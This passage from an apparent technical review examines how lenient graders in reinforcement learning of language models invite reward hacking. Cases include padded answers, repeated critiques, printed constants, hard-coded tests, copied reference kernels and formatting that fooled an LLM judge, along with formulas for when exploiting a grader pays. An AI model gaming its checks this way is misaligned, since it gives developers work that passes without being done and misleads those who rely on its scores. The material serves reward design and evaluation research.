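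The direction of the sampling error also matters. One problem asks for a polynomial whose highest value on a circle is as low as possible. The highest value at the sampled points can't be above the true one, so any error makes the candidate look better. Georgiev and colleagues therefore rechecked the results with more points after the search. In a different problem, posed by the mathematician Stephen Smale, a higher maximum earns a better score. Missing the true maximum can then only lower the score, so the agent can't gain by exploiting gaps between the sampled points.

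A wrong formula in a grader can look like a loose tolerance. Wang and colleagues point out that one AlphaEvolve grader took an absolute value after finding a function's maximum instead of before, so deep negative values didn't count. AlphaEvolve's score of 1.4557, where lower is better, is therefore for a different problem from the one stated. Georgiev and colleagues list the two problems separately and give 1.4688 for the intended one. More sample points or a smaller tolerance wouldn't have corrected the grader's formula.

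### Search and training

Some of these systems only search, while others also change the model's weights.

| System | Reward or score | Tolerance | Trains a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on SOL-ExecBench | Speed | Set for each workload | No |
| CUDA-L1 | Speed | Threshold at each position | Yes |
| Tehrani and colleagues | Correctness and speed | 0.001 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, on circles | Sum of radii | Zero | No |
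| ShinkaEvolve, on circles | Sum of radii | One in a million, or zero | No |
| ThetaEvolve, on circles | Sum of radii | One in a million | With and without |

If a search exploits a grader's tolerance, the error is in one output, which a person can repair or throw away. Training can teach a model to exploit tolerances habitually. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on circle packing also made faster progress on other problems. A habit of exploiting tolerances might also carry over, but they didn't test this.

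Their circle-packing results may show some slack. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model three times with training and three times without, and scored all the packings with the relaxed check.

| Runs | Mean sum | Best sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 65 steps | 2.6359840 | 2.6359857 |
| Untrained, 65 steps | 2.6354195 | 2.6359831 |
| Untrained, 100 steps | 2.6359541 | 2.6359834 |

The paper's headline result is 2.63598308, which is 0.0000026 below the best trained sum. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by 0.0000001 would lower the sum by that amount, and Wang and colleagues say they obtained their exact result by shrinking the radii slightly. The best trained run beat the best untrained one by only 0.0000023, so the tolerance could account for the whole lead. The lead in the mean is larger. Even against the longer untrained runs it is 0.00003, about twice what the tolerance can add, so training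 did help the model find good packings more reliably.

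## Tolerance for text answers

A correct answer can take many forms, such as "56,000" and "56000", but changing a single word or digit can make it wrong. Most text graders compare wording instead of meaning, so a rule loose enough to accept every correct form usually accepts some wrong answers too. Policies have exploited such rules mainly by writing more, with longer answers, extra guesses or repeated points.

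### Six common rules

Let $y$ be the reference and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. Most graders first normalize both texts, for example by converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation. If $n$ stands for this step, exact match is

$$R_{\text{exact}} = \mathbf{1}[n(\hat{y}) = n(y)]$$

Substring match only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \mathbf{1}[n(y) \text{ occurs in } n(\hat{y})]$$

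Word-overlap F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the texts share $c$ words and have $|\hat{y}|$ and $|y|$ words in total, their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{|\hat{y}| + |y|}$$

Edit similarity works on characters. If $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and $L$ is the length of the longer text, the similarity is

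$$S_{\text{edit}} = 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

For embedding similarity, a model turns each text into a vector, and the grader computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$S_{\text{embed}} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The sixth method is to ask a language model whether the two answers agree.

Exact match rejects all the answers in this table, including the last one, which is correct. The F1 scores assume that the grader replaces punctuation with spaces.

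| Reference | Answer | Substring match | F1 | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete file | Do not delete file | Accepts | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 2024-03-15 | 2024-03-16 | Rejects | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | Rejects | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Canberra | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra or Perth | Accepts | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Second | Rejects | 0 | 0 |

A grader that requires an edit similarity of at least 0.85 accepts both the wrong date and the wrong name. It allows one wrong character in any text of at least seven characters and three in a text of 20, so it would accept jane.doe@example.com when the reference is john.doe@example.com.

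Embedding similarity handles synonyms better than rules that compare words or characters, but it tends to be high for texts on the same subject. A grader that uses it may therefore accept "the treatment failed" when the reference answer is "the treatment worked".

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared F1 with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 question-answer pairs and found that F1 scored some answers too high and others too low. The answer $\mathbb{Z}_2$ (the integers modulo 2) scored a perfect 1.00 against $2\mathbb{Z}$ (the even integers), while "56,000" scored 0 against "56000".

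Both scores make sense if their program replaced punctuation with spaces. That would split "56,000" into two words and turn the typesetting code for the two mathematical expressions into the same three words in a different order. A program that deleted punctuation would have graded both answers correctly. Normalization is therefore part of the tolerance, though it usually gets less attention than the cutoff.

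### The cutoff for typed text

Screen agents also type, for example into search boxes and forms. *GUI-R1* gives typed text the full reward when its "semantic" F1 score against the reference is above 0.5. If that score measures ordinary word overlap, an agent that types "Do not delete file" when the reference is "delete file" earns the full reward.

Many such errors pass the cutoff. If an answer contains all $n$ words of the reference and $k$ extra ones, F1 is $2n/(2n + k)$, which is above 0.5 whenever $k$ is less than $2n$. An answer of the same length as the reference passes if more than half its words are right, so "Transfer 900 dollars to Anna" passes with a score of 0.8 against "Transfer 500 dollars to Anna".

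A cutoff also discards the ranking that F1 provides. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains the exact text "delete file" twice, "Do not delete file" once and an unrelated text once. Counting only the reward for the text, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Typed text | Rollouts | Advantage, F1 above 0.5 | Advantage, F1 as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete file | 2 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Do not delete file | 1 | +0.58 | 0 |
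| Unrelated | 1 | −1.73 | −1.63 |

*DeepResearcher* (2025) trains an agent to answer questions by searching the web. The reward is the F1 score itself, or −1 if the answer is badly formatted.

### Lists of guesses

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a simulated search engine. In early experiments with what they call an exact match reward, the models began to write excessively long answers, which were more likely to contain the correct answer. The researchers then switched to F1, which lowers the score for extra words.

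Exact match, as usually defined, can't reward a model for listing several guesses, because a single extra word makes the answer fail. Sun and colleagues use this definition for their evaluation, but their section on rewards gives no formula for the match they used in training. Their description fits a substring test, which doesn't penalize extra guesses.

F1 reduces the benefit of guessing but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to several equally likely answers of the same length, with no words in common. It can give one of them or list them all.

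| Possible answers | Average reward for naming one | Listing all, exact match | Listing all, substring match | Listing all, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

When several answers are equally likely, listing all of them gives a higher expected F1 score than picking one. When one of two answers is more likely, naming only that one gives a higher expected score only if the model assigns it a probability above two-thirds.

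Trained models don't seem to have taken this very far. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared F1 and exact match as rewards on the same search agent. Over the first 250 steps, answer length averaged 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match. The difference is in the expected direction, but answers this short can't contain many guesses. Exact match produced the shorter answers here, which also supports the reading that ZeroSearch's first reward wasn't a true exact match.

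### Rewards for covering more points

Recall on its own has the same weakness as a substring test, because it measures how much of the reference the answer covers and ignores everything else in the answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two responses, write critiques of them and pick the better one. A language model matched their critiques against human-written ones, and part of the reward depended on how well they matched. When the reward used recall, the models wrote more and more critiques, and their training reward rose while their benchmark results got worse.

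Recall had looked good before training. With the best matching model, it graded critiques correctly 94% of the time on 49 labeled examples, more often than any other rule tested.

Wang and colleagues then gave the extra reward when F1 was above 0.5. Late in longer training runs, the models began repeating identical critiques. The reward for critiques rose, but the models picked the better response less often. These experiments also used a learned model that predicted the reward, so F1 may not have been the only cause.

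Repetition can raise F1 if the grader counts each copy as a match. For example, a person makes two points, and the model makes one of them plus an irrelevant one. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and just misses the cutoff. If the model writes the correct point twice, precision rises to 0.67 and F1 to 0.57, which passes. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

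*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person shows in a video. The reward groups words with similar meanings, so "glad" can count as a match for "happy". The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words, because extra synonyms don't lower the reward and each extra word might match another emotion in the reference.

They tried three penalties, each multiplied by the reward when the model named more emotions than the reference. For each penalty, the table gives the formula, its value for six predicted emotions and two reference emotions, and the model's test score. In the formulas, $p$ is the number of predicted emotions and $m$ is the number in the reference.

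| Penalty | Value for six predictions and two references | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| $\log m / \log p$ | 0.39 | 68.05 |
| $m / p$ | 0.33 | 67.79 |
| $1 / (p - m + 1)$ | 0.20 | 67.44 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. Lian and colleagues prefer the two milder ones, because the strictest led to what they call reward degradation. But the logarithmic penalty isn't always mild. If the reference contains only one emotion, $\log m$ is zero, and a model that names two emotions gets no reward.

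The slightly lower test scores don't show that the penalties made the model worse at recognizing emotions. The test uses the same kind of metric as the reward, so it also ignores synonyms, and the model without a penalty may have gained its extra points from lucky guesses. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included a length penalty in a similar reward to prevent this exploit.

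Their model also describes the evidence for each emotion, such as a facial expression. The grader scores each description by its embedding similarity to the closest human annotation, and the average score is the reward. This measures precision but not recall, so a policy could exploit it by writing too little, since one safe description can earn as much as a complete account.

### Exact match or F1 for search agents

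Exact match is the safest of these rules against slack, but a weak policy may rarely earn a reward from it. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested whether partial credit helps in this situation. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question and changed only the reward:

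- exact match;
- F1;
- F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a well-formatted answer that shares no words with the reference.

They trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. Before training, the model answered 9.2% of them exactly right on average. The table gives the best results within the first 180 training steps, and the share of attempts on multi-step questions that the agent failed to complete.

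| Reward | Exact answers, average | Range over three seeds | Attempts not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 30.7% | 29.2–32.2% | 5.0% |
| F1 | 30.5% | 28.3–31.8% | 12.7% |
| Exact match | 27.1% | 24.9–30.1% | 22.8% |

The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, even though the test counted exact matches. If the rewards made no difference, there would be a 1 in 27 chance of this result, and a 1 in 9 chance that any one of the rewards would come last all three times.

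Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match left too many groups without a learning signal, though they didn't record how much rewards varied within groups. Their other figures make this plausible. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts were exactly right, so at least three quarters of the groups of five would have contained no correct rollout.

Most of the benefit of partial credit seems to have come from teaching the agent to finish. Exact match gives a finished but wrong answer the same 0 as an attempt that runs out of space, while F1 often gives it some credit. Among completed attempts with two searches, the most successful number of searches, the agent trained on exact match was right most often (38.6%, compared with 37.8% for F1 and 34.1% for F1 with the floor). These figures cover different sets of questions because each agent failed to complete different ones.

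The floor made the training reward misleading because it gave credit for well-formatted wrong answers. In the longest set of runs, F1 with the floor reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact answers, 20.5%. F1 alone reached a reward of 0.314 and a peak rate of 21.9%.

The result may not hold for longer training or larger groups. When the exact match run was continued to step 310 with one seed, its score rose from 24.9% to 31.8%, overtaking F1 with the floor (30.9%) but not F1 alone (35.2%). Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints on the same questions they used for the final scores, which inflates all the results, perhaps unequally.

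Xu and colleagues got the opposite result with larger models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using PPO, an older algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network. Models trained on F1 did worse than models trained on exact match, even when measured by F1.

| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
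| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

With the F1 reward, the agent answered less and less often, while the answers it did give stayed about as accurate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward being 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one, which gave the policy no reason to attempt an answer. But exact match also gives 0 for both, and F1 gives many wrong answers more than 0, so this doesn't explain why F1 did worse. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for not answering and another 0.1 for not searching stopped the decline in answering. With these penalties, F1 beat exact match, but the exact match reward had no such penalties.

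In both studies, the weaker reward produced an agent that often failed to give an answer, and a small incentive to finish helped. That incentive may matter more than the choice between exact match and F1. But it isn't always necessary. When Wan and colleagues gave a different search agent a small reward for finishing with a wrong answer, the reward had almost no effect.

### Different rules for words and numbers

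Function calls, in which a model outputs the name of a program and its arguments, often mix free text with values that must be exact. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, argue that all-or-nothing rewards penalize valid alternatives too heavily in such tasks. They score each argument separately. Numbers and yes/no values must match exactly, while text earns its ROUGE-L score, a version of F1 that counts only words in the same order. The score for a call is

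$$\text{sim}(p, g) = \frac{\sum_{k \in K_p \cap K_g} s(p_k, g_k)}{|K_p \cup K_g|}$$

where $K_p$ and $K_g$ are the sets of argument names in the predicted and reference calls, and $s$ is the score for one argument. Suppose the correct call transfers 500 dollars with the note "rent for May". A call with the right amount and the note "rent for June" scores 0.83, while one with the right note and an amount of 501 scores 0.5.

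Requiring exact matches only for numbers still leaves credit for textual near misses. A transfer to "Anna Maria Schulz" instead of "Anna Maria Schmidt" earns 0.67 for the recipient field. A designer could avoid this by also requiring exact matches for names, addresses and file paths, and using similarity only for text whose wording can vary.

Ni and colleagues compared their reward with that of ToolRL, another method for training function calls. The same fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 50.4% on the function-calling benchmark BFCL after training with their reward and 47.4% after training with ToolRL. On ACEBench, it scored 38.9% and 29.4%, respectively. ToolRL has its own specialized reward, so these comparisons don't show how much rewarding similarity improves on rewarding only exact matches.

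### Language models as judges

A language model used to check whether two answers agree also has a tolerance, but no stated threshold. It can match "Second" with "2" and still tell two different birthdays apart. Wan and colleagues found that a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, worked much better as a training reward than F1. A stronger model from the same family graded the tests, so it could have missed errors that both models make, but Wan and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and found strong agreement.

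The tolerance can depend on features unrelated to the answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared in one of 16 training runs with GPT-4o as the judge. The model learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and bold text. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of its answers to a set of factual questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su then switched to a much shorter grading prompt and hasn't seen the exploit since. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the old one failed in only one run.

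The agent trained on *Gaia2* exploited its grader by overwhelming the grader's language model with complex code, even though the grader also uses exact rules. The grader compares values such as an email's ID exactly and uses the language model only to judge flexible text such as a message's content. In search tasks, however, the only graded action is the message containing the agent's answer, so the agent could pass by deceiving the language model. A style check, the same for every task, stopped the exploit. The grader later agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, but those attempts came from agents that hadn't trained against it.

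## Partial credit and thin test suites for code

A grader can check a program by running it on test inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones, which avoids most of the trouble with comparing wording. The grader can still be lenient in two ways. It can give partial credit, so that a program earns part of the reward even if it fails some or all of its tests. It can also require a program to pass every test but use a thin test suite, with so few tests that a wrong program can pass them all and earn the full reward.

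### Credit for each test passed

The simplest form of partial credit is the share of tests that a program passes. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models for programming contests, uses a variant that stops counting at the first failure. For a program that passes $k$ of $T$ tests before it first fails, the paper compares these rewards:

$$R_{\text{all}} = \mathbf{1}[k = T], \qquad R_{\text{linear}} = \frac{k}{T}, \qquad R_{\text{squared}} = \left(\frac{k}{T}\right)^2$$

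The squared reward gives less for early tests and more for later ones than the linear reward does. A sorting program that passes nine of ten tests but crashes on an empty list earns 0.9 under the linear rule and 0.81 under the squared rule if the empty list is the last test. If it is the first test, the program earns 0 under both, because neither rule counts tests after the first failure. The order of the tests can therefore matter more than the formula. Under GRPO, squaring has no effect in a group where one program passes a few tests and the others pass none, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

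A program can earn partial credit without attempting the problem. If each test's correct output is either "YES" or "NO", a program that prints "NO" every time may pass half the tests.

The known effects of rewarding the share of tests passed are fairly mild. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared this reward with an all-or-nothing one. Partial credit clearly sped up early training and slightly raised the share of problems the final models solved at the first attempt. Models trained with partial credit did worse when given many attempts per problem. Models trained with the two rewards solved nearly the same training tasks, differing on only 97.

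*X-Coder* (2026) describes a model for programming contest problems that was also trained on the share of tests passed. Its developers read 700 of the trained model's answers and found 56 that hard-coded memorized sample inputs and outputs, and four that printed a constant or a similar guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, so they added almost nothing to the benchmark score. Hard-coding the samples could still earn partial credit in training if the samples were among the tests. The developers examined only the trained model, so the count doesn't show whether training caused this behavior.

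Errors in the tests are an argument for partial credit. About 5.3% of X-Coder's training tests had a wrong expected output. A correct program loses only a small part of its reward to such a test under the share rule, but all of it under an all-or-nothing rule. If the errors were spread evenly, 56% of suites with 15 tests would contain at least one, and no correct program could pass those suites.

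### A reward for running cleanly

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write less common programming languages, such as Lua and Fortran. A model that barely knows a language writes many programs that don't run, so a small reward for running looks like a sensible first step. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-4B on Lua contest problems. A program earned 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for finishing without an error but giving a wrong output.

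The average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward. In the outputs the researchers read, the models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0".

| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems solved | Held-out Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| 0.2 for a clean run, first model | 18.57% | 13.33% |
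| 0.2 for a clean run, second model | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The Codeforces scores are stronger evidence of harm than the LiveCodeBench scores. On LiveCodeBench, two other models trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 19.87% and 21.58%, so the second partial-credit model's score is within the normal spread. Both partial-credit models learned a good deal of Lua despite the exploit, since they scored much higher than the untrained model's 11%.

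Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, the examples in the problem statement. The models tended to hard-code the answers to those examples. The final version of Agnostics gives no partial credit.

### When printing a constant pays

The break-even formula for settling for a near miss in a numerical answer also applies here. Printing a constant earns the credit for a clean run, $c$, every time. If a share $h$ of the failed honest attempts run cleanly, a failed attempt earns $hc$ on average. With a probability $p$ of solving the task, the constant earns more when

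$$p < \frac{c\,(1 - h)}{1 - hc}$$

With $c = 0.2$ and half of the failed attempts running cleanly, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

| Failed honest attempts that run cleanly | A constant earns more when $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| All | Never |

The threshold applies to each task separately. A model with an average solve rate of 11% may solve a few problems half the time and most of them almost never. Training then favors honest attempts on the easy problems and printing constants on the hard ones, which may be why the Lua models still improved. A policy that prints "0" on a problem it can't solve loses no reward at first, but it stops making the attempts it could have learned from.

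GRPO similarly compares rewards within each group, so a clean but wrong program gets a positive advantage only if its reward of 0.2 is above the group's mean. The table shows three groups of eight rollouts, with four programs crashing in each group.

| Correct | Clean but wrong | Advantage, correct | Advantage, clean but wrong | Advantage, crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | | +1.00 | −1.00 |
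| 1 | 3 | +2.53 | 0 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |

A smaller partial credit helps only if the group contains a correct program. Lowering the credit from 0.2 to 0.02 would make the advantage of the clean failures negative in the second row but leave the first row unchanged. Groups like the one in the first row are common on hard tasks. With 32 rollouts per group, as in Agnostics, a model that solves a task 1% of the time produces no correct program in 72% of the groups for that task.

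### A reward of 0.6 for any output

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, went further and rewarded several steps on the way to a working program:

| What the program does | Reward for function |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse as Python | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

Their reasons come from a study of how code models fail on contest problems. About 60% of the failures were wrong outputs, and about 25% were programs that printed nothing, often because they computed a value but never output it. An all-or-nothing reward scores a missing print statement the same as a syntax error, even though the fix may be a single line. The best model they tested solved only 14.3% of the problems, so most attempts would have earned nothing. They also found the stages useful for debugging, because a reward that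 stays at zero doesn't show whether a model is making progress. A developer can log the stages without rewarding them.

But a program consisting of `print(0)` earns at least 0.6. With the mix of failures that Sijwali and Saha report, a failed honest attempt would earn about 0.49 if it passed no tests. Printing a constant therefore earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of solving the task is below about 22%, and every model in their study had an average success rate below that. The threshold would be higher for the smaller model they trained, because more than half of its programs didn't parse before reinforcement learning.

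Sijwali and Saha's results don't settle whether the stages helped. They tested each version of the model on 20 problems. Before reinforcement learning, 45% of the programs parsed. Two training runs with PPO lowered this to 15% and 25%. A third, which continued from the 15% model, raised it to 60% and produced the only program that passed any test. They call this a pilot and list a comparison with an all-or-nothing reward as future work.

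The reported average rewards don't fit the staged formula, so they don't show whether the model was exploiting the credit for printing. The total reward is 0.6 times the reward for function plus 0.4 times a security score, which was 1 for every program. If 60% of programs parse, the average total must be at least 0.47, but the reported figure is 0.41. The evaluation probably used the plain share of tests passed instead of the staged formula.

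### All-or-nothing rewards

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model DeepCoder for the Agentica project and the company Together AI, using an all-or-nothing reward. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* says the team rejected partial rewards because they could lead to reward hacking. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the rule is meant to stop the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling only simple edge cases. The news site The Decoder reports that the grader used the 15 hardest tests for problems that had many.

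The Agnostics experiment supports this reasoning, but DeepCoder's results don't test it. DeepCoder scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, up from 53.0% for the model it started from, but new training data and a longer context window also contributed to the gain.

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't help if a wrong solution can earn the full amount. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write GPU kernels. A kernel scored 0 if its output was wrong, and otherwise 0.3 plus its speed relative to the standard PyTorch code. They had also tried giving credit for kernels that compiled or ran, but the model then produced kernels that compiled but were incorrect.

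When a 7-billion-parameter model received credit only for correct output, it copied the PyTorch reference program or called it from its own code. The output was correct, but the model hadn't written a kernel. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a correct kernel, such copies are probably the only outputs in the group with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalization then reinforces them strongly.

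In a group of 16, a copy that is the only output to score has an advantage of +3.87, whatever its score. If the group also contains eight honest kernels that run 20% faster than the reference, the copy, which runs at the reference's speed, has an advantage of +0.64, while each honest kernel has +0.91. Training still reinforces the copy, but much less than before and less than the honest kernels. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that a loosely specified reward only partly explains hacking, and that training dynamics also matter.

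Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. It still cheated on some tasks by rewriting only the simple operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch, so they gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

They also found a way to reward unfinished work without rewarding compilation. Many kernels that scored 0 were one small fix away from working, so they let the model revise its kernel over several turns. The reward for turn $t$ adds the discounted scores $S_i$ of the later turns, up to the last turn $n$:

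$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} 0.4^{\,i-t}\, S_i$$

A broken kernel earns at least 0.52 if it leads to one that scores 1.3 on the next turn, and nothing if no later kernel works. With this training, the best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of PyTorch, up from 0.85 with training on single attempts. Both methods produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of tasks.

### How wrong programs pass a thin suite

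A program that gives a wrong output on a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs passes all $T$ tests with probability $(1 - \epsilon)^T$ if the tests are a random sample of inputs.

| Inputs with a wrong output | Passes 3 tests | Passes 105 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 35% |
| 5% | 86% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 51% | Almost never |

The tests for a task usually stay the same throughout training, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. This makes the grading error systematic, like the error from a numerical tolerance. But the error is specific to the task, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually useless for another.

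Luo, Tan and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests in public datasets produced misleading rewards and destabilized training. They kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests, but this filter doesn't remove test suites too thin to reject a wrong program.

### Training on three tests or on a hundred

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang changed only the tests to measure how a thin suite affects training. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+, an extended version, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. One set of runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the added tests instead. Both sets used the same 250 tasks and five random seeds, with 400 steps of GRPO and eight rollouts per group. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct.

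Zhang then used the larger suites to score all the models on 292 other problems. The analysis plan, fixed in advance, treated a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points as harmless.

The thin suite raised the average training reward by 8.37 points. On the other problems, the models trained on the larger suite scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The extra reward therefore didn't correspond to any measurable gain or loss in ability.

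The larger suite contains errors too, so some of the extra reward went to correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the added ones. About 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. Some of the others failed because an added test rejected correct code, used inputs that the task rules out, or expected a different convention. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the audit found more faulty tests, so counting every failure on the larger suite as a wrong program would have overstated the problem.

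Two other models gave similar results:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong, among apparent false positives | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Share of apparent false positives during training | Flat | Fell slightly | Flat |
| Groups with a pass in which every pass was an apparent false positive | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The last row shows that in about one in eight of the groups where any program passed, training reinforced only programs that failed the larger suite.

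The average could hide damage on particular problems. With the Qwen model, the larger suite led by 1.60 points on the 47 test problems whose original tests were leaky, and by almost nothing on the others. But Zhang looked for this difference only after seeing the data, and it was reversed for the DeepSeek model, at −1.39 points. For the Llama model, it was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

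### Selecting errors the model already made

According to Zhang, training selected errors that the models already made and didn't teach them to exploit the tests. False positives were about as common in the first training steps as later, at roughly 15% of rewarded programs for the Qwen model. If the Qwen model had been learning to exploit the tests, that share should have grown.

Zhang also sampled programs from the three models before any training and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. For the most frequent error, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one program that passed. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. This evidence suggests that the wrong programs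 were ordinary errors that happened to pass the original tests.

A further experiment ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps with three seeds each, and the share of false positives again didn't grow. The result is reliable for the DeepSeek model, but the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points for the Llama model.

### Why this differs from the collapses

Egashira and colleagues saw plateaus and collapses when they put systematic errors into an arithmetic grader, but Zhang found no measurable harm from systematic errors in a real test suite. One reason may be that training had more chances to reinforce the same error in the arithmetic experiments, where a single trick, such as writing the word "python", worked on all 32,000 sums in a run. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, or 800 groups for 250 tasks, so each task came up only about three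 times and training had few chances to reinforce an error that worked on only one task.

There was also little improvement for the thin suite to disrupt, since both versions of the Qwen model gained only about two points on the test problems. Arithmetic accuracy, by comparison, rose by 65 points or more with an exact grader. A plateau would have been hard to see in such a small gain. The upper bound on the loss, 0.75 points, is more than a third of the total gain, so the thin suite could have prevented a sizable part of the improvement without this showing in the results.

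The share of false positives was also low at the start, when about 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, accuracy still kept rising when that share was 10%.

The result therefore applies to short runs on short tasks, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is hard to predict how a larger model would behave. It would solve more tasks, so there would be fewer groups in which only wrong programs earn reward, which is why Baronio and colleagues moved to a stronger model. But it might also be better at guessing what the tests check and writing programs that do only that.

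## Testing a grader before training

A developer can find many of a grader's faults before training by running it first on outputs known to be right or wrong, and then on outputs from real models. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and each misses faults that another can find.

| Test | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the reference answer | Correct forms that the grader rejects, and limits that are too wide | Mistakes that nobody thought of |
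| Generate wrong outputs automatically | Wrong outputs that a stricter grader rejects | Faults that both graders share |
| Sample the untrained model | Wrong outputs that the model already produces | Rare outputs, and those it produces only after training |
| Have a capable model attack the grader | Wrong outputs that take some ingenuity to find | Exploits beyond the attacker's ability, and some plain numerical slack |

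### Altering the reference answer

Xin tested math graders without relying on human judgment. Adding a period to a correct answer doesn't change its meaning, so rejecting the result is a false negative. Adding 1 to a correct answer makes it wrong, so accepting the result is a false positive. Xin applied 43 such transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders, two of which were different settings of math-verify, an open-source library.

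| Grader | Correct rewrites accepted | Correct rewrites that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures under math-verify's default setting, so a large part of the problem is easy to fix. The percentages don't predict how many correct answers each grader would reject in training, because models don't produce all these forms equally often.

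Xin counted crashes separately from rejections, because otherwise a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all. The grader with three kinds of comparison crashed on 12.7% of the correct rewrites and accepted the rest. It was also the one that accepted off-by-one answers for values of 10,000 or more, so testing only on correct rewrites would have missed its worst fault.

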